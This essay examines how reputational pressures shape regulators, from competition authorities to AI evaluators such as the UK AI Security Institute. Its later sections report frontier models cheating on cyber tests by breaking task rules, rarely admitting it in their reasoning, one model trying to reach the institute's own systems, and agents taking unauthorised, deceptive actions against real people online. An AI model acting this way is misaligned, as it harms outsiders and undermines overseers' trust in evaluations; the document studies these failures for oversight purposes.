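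Ibáñez and Toffel had data only on the violations that inspectors recorded, so they had to infer how many went unrecorded. Some of the extra violations cited after a bad visit could be trivial ones that an inspector would normally let pass, in which case more citations would not mean better protection. Late in the day, however, inspectors could easily miss serious problems as well as trivial ones.

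A manager could reduce these errors without changing anyone's motives, by giving inspectors fewer visits a day or sending them to the riskiest places in the morning. Such changes would do little about an auditor who fears losing a client. Inspection records should help distinguish the two causes. If inspectors are tired, the same inspector will find fewer violations in the afternoon regardless of who owns the kitchen, whereas if they are avoiding trouble, the number should depend on who might complain and not on the time of day.

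## What does the record of competition authorities show?

Cartels are secret agreements between competing companies to fix prices or share out customers. A competition authority knows how many it has convicted, but nobody knows how many others are operating or how many never formed because companies feared punishment. Researchers cannot check for missed cartels the way they can check a food inspection, by sending a second team to the same kitchen.

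An authority that convicts few cartels may be bad at finding them, or it may have deterred companies so well that few cartels exist. Harrington (2009), in *Evaluating and Understanding a Competition Authority*, called this problem "the case of the missing metric". Officials report what they can count. In 2007 the head of antitrust at the US Justice Department told Congress that offenders had received almost 30,000 days in jail, a record. The following year, the European competition commissioner estimated that one year's cases would save customers at least €13.8 billion. Harrington noted that such statements left out how many cartels were still active and how many competition policy had prevented.

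Securities regulators can inflate their totals with duplicate and easy cases, but a count of convictions can mislead even if every case is separate and serious. Suppose one country has 20 cartels and its authority convicts 10 of them, while another country has 60 and its authority convicts 18. The second authority wins more convictions, but it convicts only 30% of its country's cartels, compared with half in the first, and leaves 42 unpunished, compared with 10.

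### When counting convictions does harm

Harrington (2011), in *When is an antitrust authority not aggressive enough in fighting cartels?*, worked out when an authority that wants as many convictions as possible will also do what is best for the public. In the model, the chance that a cartel is punished is σ = q × r × s, where

- q is the chance that somebody discovers the cartel, which the authority cannot change;
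- r is the share of discovered cartels that the authority prosecutes, which is the only thing it chooses;
- s is the chance of winning a case, which falls as the caseload grows because staff have less time for each one.

Fewer cartels form when a larger share of cartels is convicted, so the public wants that share to be as high as possible. The competition authority wants as many convictions as possible, and that number is the share convicted multiplied by the number of cartels.

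These aims do not conflict if cartels are very hard to discover, because an authority seeking convictions will then prosecute every case it finds, as it should. They also do not conflict if staff would lose too many cases by prosecuting everything. The public is then better off if the authority drops some cases, and Harrington proved that an authority seeking convictions will drop the share that is best for the public. In both situations, cartels remain so common that a higher chance of punishment still produces more convictions.

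The aims conflict when the authority has plenty of staff and cartels are easy to discover and convict. For simplicity, we assume that the share of industries with a cartel is 1 − σ.

| Chance of punishment (σ) | Industries with a cartel | Industries with a convicted cartel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 16% |

If prosecuting every case would raise the chance of punishment to 80%, the public would want the authority to do so. But the authority gets the most convictions when that chance is 50%, so it does not prosecute some cases that it could have won.

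Harrington did not test whether any real authority behaves like this. The model assumes that officials hold back cases they could win so that enough cartels survive to provide future convictions, though an official who expects to leave in two years would gain little from doing so. The model also leaves out the decision that matters most for an evaluator, how hard to look, because the authority cannot change the chance of discovery.

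Harrington and the economist Chang developed a related model in which the same thing can happen in a more plausible way. Many authorities offer leniency, meaning a reduced penalty, to cartel members who confess. This reduces the number of cartels if the authority keeps up its other work. But an authority that wants convictions may be so busy with confessions that it prosecutes a smaller share of the cartels it hears about in other ways. The number of cartels can then rise even though the programme appears to succeed.

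### Cases that authorities leave alone

Harrington (2022) wrote in *Developing More Vigorous Anti-Cartel Enforcement by Promoting Deterrence* that the US Justice Department had an excellent record of prosecuting explicit price-fixing, especially when a cartel member confessed, but had shown little interest in screening prices or bids for signs of collusion. Such screening had uncovered cartels in South African cement, South Korean subway construction and Brazilian petrol. In a 2016 survey, 15 of 27 competition authorities said they did some screening.

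The department also left some kinds of cases to others. For almost 40 years, it had not prosecuted a company for inviting a competitor to collude. When companies appeared to coordinate through public statements, such as calls with investors, it left the matter to private lawsuits. In 1994 it settled a case against airlines that had announced price increases in advance. The settlement avoided the risk of losing at trial but produced no court ruling, and 28 years later companies still did not know when such announcements were illegal.

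Harrington attributed these gaps partly to the wish for visible success. Screening starts from economic evidence instead of a witness, so it may not lead to the easiest cases. Officials judged by the share of cases they win, rather than the number, have even more reason to avoid screening, because a smaller caseload leaves more staff for each case.

Harrington accepts that the department may instead have lacked money, or relied on private lawsuits to punish the rest. He thinks neither explanation is enough, since screening needs only a few economists and assistants, and customers in the median case recovered only 52% of their losses. Even so, the evidence shows what the department neglected more clearly than why. An official who cared only about deterrence might also avoid a doubtful case, because losing it in public would show companies what they could get away with.

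Outsiders usually cannot check how competition authorities choose their cases. Brook and Cseres's *Priority Setting as the Blind Spot of Administrative Law Enforcement* examines how the European Commission and the authorities of the UK and 27 EU countries set priorities, using legal documents, questionnaires and interviews with officials up to December 2020. Many legal systems have few or no rules on how authorities should choose cases. Courts mostly examine the cases that authorities pursue and pay little attention to how they selected them. Brook and Cseres ask how anyone could then tell whether an authority made its choices for the public or to improve its own reputation.

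The study proposes judging priority-setting by its effectiveness, efficiency, independence, transparency and accountability. These aims can conflict, so no single system does best on all five. For example, an authority that must investigate every complaint is easier to hold to account than one that can drop complaints freely, but it may have no time left to investigate a large, hidden cartel. The study is good evidence that self-serving choices would be hard to detect, but it did not measure how often officials make them.

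The OECD background note *Case prioritisation and prosecutorial discretion by competition authorities* (2026) reports how 30 authorities answered a survey in February 2026. Fourteen could dismiss a complaint without investigating it, another 14 could do so if they gave reasons, and two had little choice. Half published guidelines on how they set priorities, and nine had no written guidelines.

The survey also asked what influenced a typical decision. Seventeen authorities said substantive matters, such as potential harm, counted for more than procedural ones, such as complexity and available staff. Thirteen said the two counted equally, and none said procedure counted for more. These answers are only partly reassuring, because few authorities would tell the OECD that they choose cases for their own convenience.

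The note advises that, other things being equal, a case is more attractive if it is simpler, safer and has measurable results. This is sensible for an organisation with limited staff. But complicated, risky and hard-to-measure cases are often the ones nobody else takes on, so an authority can follow this advice in good faith and still miss the same kinds of problem year after year. The OECD recognises some of the danger. It points out that a difficult case may be worth bringing to clarify the law, that ignoring a problem can also damage an authority's reputation, and that individual officials' interests may differ from those of their organisation.

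### Simple rules and appeals to the courts

Companies can appeal against an authority's decisions, so its officials must consider what judges will accept. *On the choice of legal standards* (Katsoulacos, 2019) models how this affects the rules an authority applies. Suppose a dominant manufacturer offers shops a discount if they buy almost everything from it. Under a per se rule, the discount is illegal because of its form. Under an effects-based rule, the authority must study the market and show that the discount is likely to cause harm. This takes longer, but for many practices it makes the authority less likely to punish harmless conduct or permit harmful conduct. Price-fixing cartels are an exception because they are so reliably harmful that a simple ban works well.

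In the model, officials care about good enforcement and about their reputation, which improves when they issue more decisions against companies and suffers when courts annul those decisions. Each decision takes fewer resources under simple rules, so the authority can issue more of them.

As an invented example, suppose an authority can make 12 decisions a year under a simple rule or four with full economic analysis, and that courts annul 30% of the simple decisions and 10% of the others. It would expect 3.6 annulments under the simple rule and 0.4 with full analysis. If each decision adds one point to its reputation and each annulment subtracts two, the simple rule gives the authority 4.8 points and full analysis gives it 3.2. If each annulment subtracts three points, full analysis is better, with 2.8 points against 1.2. An authority that fears losing in court therefore prefers simple rules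 when it also wants many decisions and can tolerate some defeats, not because of the fear alone.

Katsoulacos proved that an authority of this kind may choose a simpler rule than the courts think best, but never a more demanding one. It is more likely to choose the simpler rule if it cares only about its reputation, if it does not know which rule the courts will apply, or if extra analysis is expensive compared with the risk of an annulment. The theory can explain evidence that courts annul decisions more often when authorities have used either very little economic analysis or a great deal.

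Authorities may also use simple rules because courts prefer them. Katsoulacos also showed that courts favour simpler rules if they see their task as protecting competitors from disadvantage rather than protecting consumers' welfare. Many European courts take roughly this view, so European authorities might rely on simple rules even if none of their officials cared about reputation.

### Headline cases and long-term investment

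Some American agencies have chosen very ambitious cases. *Consume or Invest* (Kovacic and Hyman, 2016) explains this by their leaders' short time in office. Leaders can "consume", by launching prominent cases and new rules, or "invest", by hiring and training staff, doing research and improving how the agency makes decisions. A big case brings a leader publicity as soon as it begins, and perhaps a better job later, while most of the benefits of investment go to the leader's successors. American presidential appointees have a median tenure of 2.5 years, so many leave before anyone knows how their cases will end.

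The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued the eight largest American oil refiners in 1973, when petrol prices had risen and Congress wanted action. It spent eight years gathering evidence, then dropped the case before trial. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969, on the last day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, leaving later administrations to run the case. It gave up in 1982 after a 700-day trial. During the 1970s the FTC also pursued about a dozen other demanding competition cases and almost 30 major sets of rules, far more than its staff could handle.

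Leaders can resist such pressure. In 2006 senators berated the FTC's chair, Deborah Majoras, over petrol prices after two hurricanes. The agency's staff had found no collusion between suppliers, and Majoras refused to promise enforcement action that would achieve nothing.

Kovacic and Hyman think the FTC achieved a better balance in health care. It began in the 1970s with a case against the American Medical Association's restrictions on advertising, and over the following decades combined lawsuits with research, public hearings and advice to other parts of government. It lost challenges to hospital mergers for more than a decade before it started to win them. Between 2013 and 2015 it won three health-care cases in the Supreme Court. Kovacic and Hyman want agencies to keep litigating, since companies soon learn to ignore a regulator that never sues, but they want leaders to check beforehand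 whether the agency can finish what it starts.

Kovacic chaired the FTC and spent two years on the oil case, and Hyman was a special counsel there, so their account is well informed. But they chose their examples knowing the outcomes. The medical advertising case is also on their list of the cases that overloaded the FTC in the 1970s, and an observer at the time might have struggled to tell it from a headline-seeking gamble. Much of their evidence for the health-care programme is court victories, which do not show how much harmful conduct the FTC missed.

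### How Mexico's authority won a reputation and lost in court

Mexico's competition authority benefited greatly from headline cases at first, but they later harmed it. Congress passed the country's competition law in 1992, while Mexico was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States and Canada. The new authority had little support at home, could impose only small fines, and depended on the president to appoint its commissioners.

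Arslan (2024), in *Mexico’s battle with monopolies*, studied what the Mexican authority did next, using 48 interviews with competition experts in 2019, official records and newspaper reports. From 1999 to 2018 the authority punished companies for abusing a dominant position in 24 cases, compared with seven for the two American agencies together and 29 for the European Commission. The agencies' powers differ, so the comparison is rough. Telecommunications companies accounted for 44% of the Mexican cases and 89% of the fines, although these companies had close ties to the governing parties.

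Former officials told Arslan that they had wanted the publicity. One former commissioner said the authority's leaders "do need to sell what they are doing". The strategy worked, and Congress strengthened the law in 2006, 2011 and 2013. Shortly before the 2011 vote, the authority fined the mobile phone company Telcel about $1 billion. One official expected the fine to defeat the bill, but legislators took it as proof that the authority would use its powers and passed the bill within a month.

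Courts overturned many of the decisions. Mexican companies can challenge official acts through a procedure called *amparo*, in which judges insist on the letter of the law. By 2004 the courts had not upheld any sanction against Telmex, the dominant landline company, and the authority had collected only 19% of its fines. Some of these defeats were avoidable. The former commissioner recalled that the authority's president once refused to let a company's lawyers use internal records because it would waste time, and that the authority lost the case over this four years later. In the Telcel case, the authority had increased the fine for a repeat offence, but the conduct behind the second offence predated the first. The courts overturned the fine, and in 2012 the authority accepted promises about Telcel's future conduct instead.

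The authority then turned to cartels, which are easier to prove because they often leave records of meetings. It had also gained the power to raid offices without warning and offer leniency. It punished cartels in medicines, pensions, nappies and cooking gas, attracted wide press coverage, and won almost every appeal. After 2013 it punished only three abuses of dominance. Some decline was inevitable because Congress had moved telecommunications to a new regulator that year. Supporters of the change had expected the authority to pursue monopolies in other industries, but it did not.

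This is unusually direct evidence of a reputational motive because it comes from the officials themselves, although most of the events were years old when Arslan interviewed them. It is less clear that the motive made the authority worse at finding problems. An earlier OECD report estimated that weak competition in telecommunications had cost Mexican consumers $129.2 billion between 2005 and 2009, so the search for publicity led officials to a very serious problem. They neglected the careful procedure that would have made their decisions last. The move to cartels looks more like a preference for defensible output, but cartels also do real harm, and nobody knows how many abuses of dominance the authority has missed since.

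### What carries over to evaluators that cannot prosecute

The work of Harrington and Katsoulacos is mostly theoretical, while Kovacic and Hyman rely on experience and selected cases. Brook and Cseres, the OECD and Arslan collected evidence more systematically, but none measured an authority's detection rate. So their findings can suggest where to look for symbolic assurance in AI testing, but not how common it is.

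A low count is as ambiguous for an AI evaluator as it is for a competition authority. An evaluator that reports few dangers may have weak tests or may be testing safe models. It cannot fine anyone, so it discourages carelessness only if a bad report would lose the developer customers or delay a release. If that threat is real, developers will fix problems before the evaluator sees the model, and the evaluator will have fewer to report. A funder that rewarded the number of findings would then be penalising the evaluator for discouraging carelessness.

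Katsoulacos's argument applies more loosely to AI evaluators, because no court can annul their reports. The closest equivalent is a public objection from the developer. Like the company in Leaver's model, a developer is likely to complain when an evaluator reports a danger, but not when the evaluator misses one.

The choice between consuming and investing doesn't depend on legal powers, so it applies readily to AI evaluators. Their leaders can spend their budget on a quick report about a famous new model, or on better tools and experienced staff that may not produce anything to announce for a year or two.

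Mexico's example is harder for an evaluator to follow. The Mexican authority became powerful by embarrassing large companies, which could take it to court but could not stop it from investigating them again. But a developer that voluntarily lets an evaluator test its models can withhold the next one.

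## What pressures do government AI institutes face, and how have they responded?

Both a developer and its home government can stop a government institute from testing a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies not to give the institute their models voluntarily.

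### Who can withhold what

The British institute and its American counterpart answer to much the same audiences.

| Audience | What it can withhold |
|---|---|
| Ministers and political appointees | Money, a mandate and political backing |
| Developers | Early access to models, and versions with the safeguards switched off |
| Security agencies | Expert help, and knowledge of real attackers |
| Scientists | Their respect, and their willingness to work there |
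| The public | Trust, which affects an institute mainly through politicians |

The British institute has far more money than the American centre. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has £360 million in government funding. But it pays less than private companies, so it has to attract researchers partly through interesting work and a good reputation. Researchers can judge a test better than a minister can, so an institute that depends on them should have more reason to make its tests rigorous.

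The effect of depending on developers is less clear. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). The institute now tests companies' models, but the companies decide whether to submit them.

Other governments also follow the institutes' work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it, and published its findings six days after the announcement. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many countries then wanted to learn from the institute (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). An alarming finding can therefore greatly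 improve an institute's reputation, at least when the developer has already said that its model is dangerous.

### Changes of name and mandate

The British institute started with a broad remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included both safety and security, and gave the institute the aim of ensuring that the country was not "caught off guard by progress at the frontier". Since being renamed the AI Security Institute, it has continued to publish research on chatbots and voters, flattery by AI models and productivity at work, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. It evidently still works on more than national security, though a list of publications can't show which projects it dropped.

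The American centre's political instructions have changed more. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed "safety" from its name in June 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). He also said the centre would keep AI systems secure. Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick wanted the centre to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

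Within a year the White House wanted more testing. When the centre announced new testing agreements in May 2026, a spokesperson said it had also updated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 2 June the White House issued an executive order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In August the government completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

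Reputation theory predicts that an institute will adjust its public image to suit the audience that most threatens it. The institutes' names fit this prediction, but politicians chose those names, so the institutes may only have been following orders. It would be better evidence if staff had changed what they tested without being told to.

### The September 2026 access episode

The June order also gave the US government access to certain powerful models before any other "trusted partner" (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). This kind of policy soon affected the British institute.

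On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of a model's pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, as Kelly (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

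*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request for a US review came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day, and the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

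On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, and The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) added in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's most restricted models, it lasted at least 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

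The institute was also short of testing capacity for part of this time. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests after an accident in July, described below, and resumed most of its work only around 1 October. Some of the tests the White House prevented might not have happened even without its intervention.

On 28 September, four days after Politico's story and while the restriction was in force, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This counts against the symbolic account, because an institute that chose what to publish out of fear of losing access should have avoided annoying American developers. The evidence is not decisive, though. The White House had imposed the restriction, so softening a finding about OpenAI might not have helped, and the institute may have settled the publication date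 weeks earlier.

The day after the reported reversal, the AI Security Institute published its views on how developers should manage risk in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for them. An organisation worried about access would want to give that reassurance, but it is also a statement of fact, because the institute has no power to mandate anything.

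The episode is good evidence that the institute's access depends on people it cannot control. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the institute's tests, because a thorough evaluator would have lost access in the same way as one that tested only for show.

### How the institutes measure their own work

The institute's early reports on itself mostly described the staff and time it had put into its work. Its chair wrote in a progress report that the British technology department employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers about a year later (AI Security Institute (2024)). A review of its first year mentioned the thousands of hours staff had spent building tests (AI Security Institute). A new organisation can reasonably report these figures, but they don't measure how good the tests are.

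Later figures for the UK's AI Security Institute describe its output. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that the institute had evaluated 22 anonymised models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or make them do illicit tasks, and had identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. About 3.4% of the attempts therefore succeeded, but one weakness can produce thousands of successes, much as one fraud could produce several enforcement actions at the SEC. These totals therefore don't show how many separate problems the testers found. At the time of the report, the institute had published only two detailed evaluations of named models.

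The department's annual report credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That count is closer to a measure of substantive findings. OpenAI and Anthropic have supported the claim, saying that British and American government researchers found previously unknown weaknesses in their systems (CyberScoop). The companies had seen the details and could tell whether the weaknesses were real, although they benefit from being seen to cooperate. The dozens found could be most of the serious vulnerabilities or a small fraction of them.

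Outsiders cannot always find out which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Commercial confidentiality is a plausible reason. But when the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing, kept a finding private, or never had access to the model.

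Some of the institute's research comes much closer to measuring detection. In 2026 it published evidence that standard evaluations, which cap the computing power an AI agent may use, measure different abilities when testers raise the cap. It had earlier compared ten ways to detect models that deliberately underperform. An institute that wanted only to look diligent would have little reason to publish evidence that ordinary tests, including its own, could understate a danger. But scientists admire such work, so it could also improve the institute's technical reputation.

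### Five models that cheated

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on cheating by models, which could have undermined many of the institute's own results. In the institute's cyber tests, models must obey certain rules while they look for a hidden flag. The paper defined cheating as reaching the goal by going outside the task or breaking its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

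*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the study tried to cheat, and gives the rates based on 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

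Researchers used another AI model to monitor the records of each run for cheating, and checked this monitor against examples that people had found by hand. This let them estimate how often the monitor missed cheating, which evaluators rarely do for their own methods. They described the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor could still miss some attempts. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often did not mention the cheating.

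Cheating would mainly cause false alarms, because a model that looks up the answer appears more capable than it is. The institute said that its staff read the records behind all its published capability results, and that it knew of no successful cheating in them. It also admitted that checking might become harder as models improve, and that pressure to work quickly could leave evaluators too little time for it.

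The study shows that the institute looked for flaws in its own measurements and found them. Publishing it gave critics a reason to doubt the institute's scores, but it could also have protected the institute's reputation, because other evaluators had already met the problem. NIST reported that the American centre had also found agents cheating, and had built a tool to search its old test records for more cases. Once the problem was widely known, an institute that never mentioned it would have looked naive. Reputation and scientific honesty were therefore both reasons to publish, and the study doesn't show which mattered more.

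The study also reported that staff had accidentally made one test impossible to solve, and that the model kept trying until it attempted to reach the institute's own systems from outside. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. After this warning, the institute strengthened its systems but did not review its internet policy in time to prevent a more serious incident, which began four days after it published the study.

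### The August disclosure

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total, including attempts to deceive people. The attempts failed, and investigators found no evidence of real harm.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then searched all 122 runs for similar behaviour, contacted the people and organisations affected, and worked with GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place, to remove what the agents had left behind. They also began checking earlier evaluations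 and planned an independent review by METR.

In the report, the institute admits several mistakes. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access but had not told the agents how they were allowed to use it. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible to finish within its rules. Nobody was using a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. The institute had accepted these risks with weaker models, and concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

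Other parts of the report are more protective. The institute called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and described the behaviour as exactly what it existed to uncover. It wrote that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended, and 92% did. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The response was prompt, but it began late because nobody noticed the behaviour for up to three days after it started on 25 July.

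The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designed evaluations, with help from the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It then resumed most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month the institute published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

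Research on blame avoidance would predict much of this. Concealment would probably have failed, because GitHub, both developers and several members of the public already knew about parts of the failure, and OpenAI published its own account of this incident and of another during a different outside evaluator's test. With the story going to come out, admitting mistakes and announcing remedies was also a sensible way to limit blame, as it had been for English ministers during the examinations scandal.

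The disclosure still had drawbacks. Shepparton News took the incident as a sign of lax safeguards in agent testing. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would review the conditions for outside testing, including requests for internet access. The review could make future tests safer but less like a real attack, and so more likely to miss a danger. Some commentators suspected that such incidents were stunts to advertise the power of developers' products (Pinsent Masons). That is unlikely in the British case, because the admitted mistakes mostly embarrassed the institute.

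The pause is harder to interpret because it protected both the public from another accident and the institute from another scandal. It also led the institute to run fewer of its most demanding tests while companies were releasing new models. An organisation concerned only with protecting itself might have paused those tests for much longer.

The review of past evaluations should provide better evidence of the institute's motive for disclosure. If the institute reports an earlier incident that nobody outside could have discovered, fear of exposure would not explain the disclosure. That fear would remain a possible explanation if the institute reports only what GitHub or a developer could have revealed.

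### The Zero Energy result

Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network that the AI Security Institute has built. Its designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find and exploit a real weakness. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared those two models with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

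The test favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than they should have had. If the runs were independent, twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely unless the true success rate under these conditions was above about 78%. But repeating the test does not correct an error that every run shares. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures suggest that the access was not enough by itself. Running the test again without the mistake would show how much it mattered.

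The result is a substantive finding about a real ability, and the test could tell a stronger model from a weaker one. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience. The result is weaker evidence that the institute will publish things its audiences dislike. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, so the finding supported the developer's position. It also earned worldwide coverage, which an institute interested only in publicity would have welcomed.

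Two admissions are more telling. The institute revealed that the speed of progress had caught it off guard (Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)), although the government had created it to prevent such surprises. It also disclosed the setup error, which few outsiders could have noticed and which made its most dramatic result less impressive. Scientific honesty explains this disclosure more simply than reputation theory does, and at least as well. Reputation theory can also explain it, because scientists value candour and OpenAI might have spotted the mistake. The paper's abstract mentions the disabled safeguards but not the error, so someone who reads only the abstract would think the test cleaner than it was.

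### American evaluations of Chinese models

The American centre's political incentive is most obvious when it tests Chinese models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the centre to examine them for, among other things, agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. That autumn the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than leading American ones, were easier to misuse and repeated more of the party's claims. Lutnick presented the report as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Some open-source developers called the report political, because it had found no spyware or hidden backdoor and treated weaknesses common in freely downloadable models as a national threat.

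Politics could affect the centre's choices more easily than its measurements, including which models it tests, which American models it compares them with, and which result it puts first. Political direction does not make the measurements wrong, because a model may be easy to misuse regardless of who benefits from the finding.

British work provides only a partial check, because the British institute also needs the US government's goodwill. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. The same month, the British institute reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Chinese developers can be behind and catching up at the same time, but an official who heard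 only the joint finding might feel more secure than one who heard both.

The idea of political usefulness has the same weakness as reputation theory, because it can fit almost any result. A large gap lets an administration boast about American technology, while a small one helps it argue for tighter export controls.

Access may also explain why institutes publish more about Chinese models. An institute can test models such as DeepSeek's without permission, so their developers cannot punish it by withholding the next one. It therefore risks little by publishing a critical report, even if no politician has asked for it. Tests of American models with downloadable weights would help separate the two explanations, since their developers cannot withhold them either. Access would be the better explanation if the American centre examined those models as often and reported their weaknesses as prominently,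 and politics would be if it was harsh only about the Chinese ones.

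## What pressures do independent AI evaluators face?

Unlike government institutes, independent evaluators have no minister to complain to when a developer refuses them access to a model. When an evaluator works in partnership with a developer, the developer can influence nearly every stage of the evaluation, from the choice of tester to the paragraph about the results in the release documents.

### How developers and evaluators arrange a test

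*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the state of outside assessment at the end of 2025. It found that developers and evaluators mostly negotiate confidential, one-off contracts, so others rarely see the terms. The developer can influence when a test happens, what it covers and how much of it becomes public.

A developer can also choose its evaluator, which matters even if everyone is honest. It could hire excellent biologists to test a model whose main danger is hacking, and it would get an accurate report about the wrong risk. Because the developer chooses, a paid evaluator has the same reason to please it as a food auditor has to please the supplier that pays for the audit. An unpaid evaluator also has a reason to please the developer, because it wants access to the next model.

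Access and time constrain what even a determined tester can find. Most evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers, without seeing its internal workings. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators tend to examine what is easiest to see, often without meaning to. Evaluators may test the public model while the developer uses a riskier version internally, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. An accurate report can also go out of date within days if the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter.

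Some contracts have let developers approve an evaluator's report before publication. The developer writes its own account of the test in the model's system card. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms or don't name them at all, so readers cannot look up what the evaluator concluded. A developer could also quote "we found no evidence" and leave out that the evaluator had only three weeks.

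These are opportunities for a developer to get an agreeable or narrow result. They don't show how often developers take them.

### The rules at METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on payment. The table compares METR's account of its funding and the terms of its largest recent exercise with Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

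| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Takes donations but no money from AI companies; accepts free use of their models | Generally charges the client a fair market price, which never depends on the result |
| Conflicts of interest | Refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies; promises to disclose conflicts it cannot remove | Refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates; staff with a financial interest stand aside |
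| Publication | Let companies redact their confidential information but not veto the report | Refuses work that would misrepresent its research; redacts sensitive information |

Apollo defends charging for evaluations by arguing that the field should become a normal industry that pays people fairly for skilled work. It does not allow fees that depend on results, which prevents the crudest kind of pressure. But a client that dislikes a report can still hire another evaluator next time. Apollo's published norms also leave open whether a client may block publication, and an evaluator that never misrepresents its findings may still have to keep some of them private.

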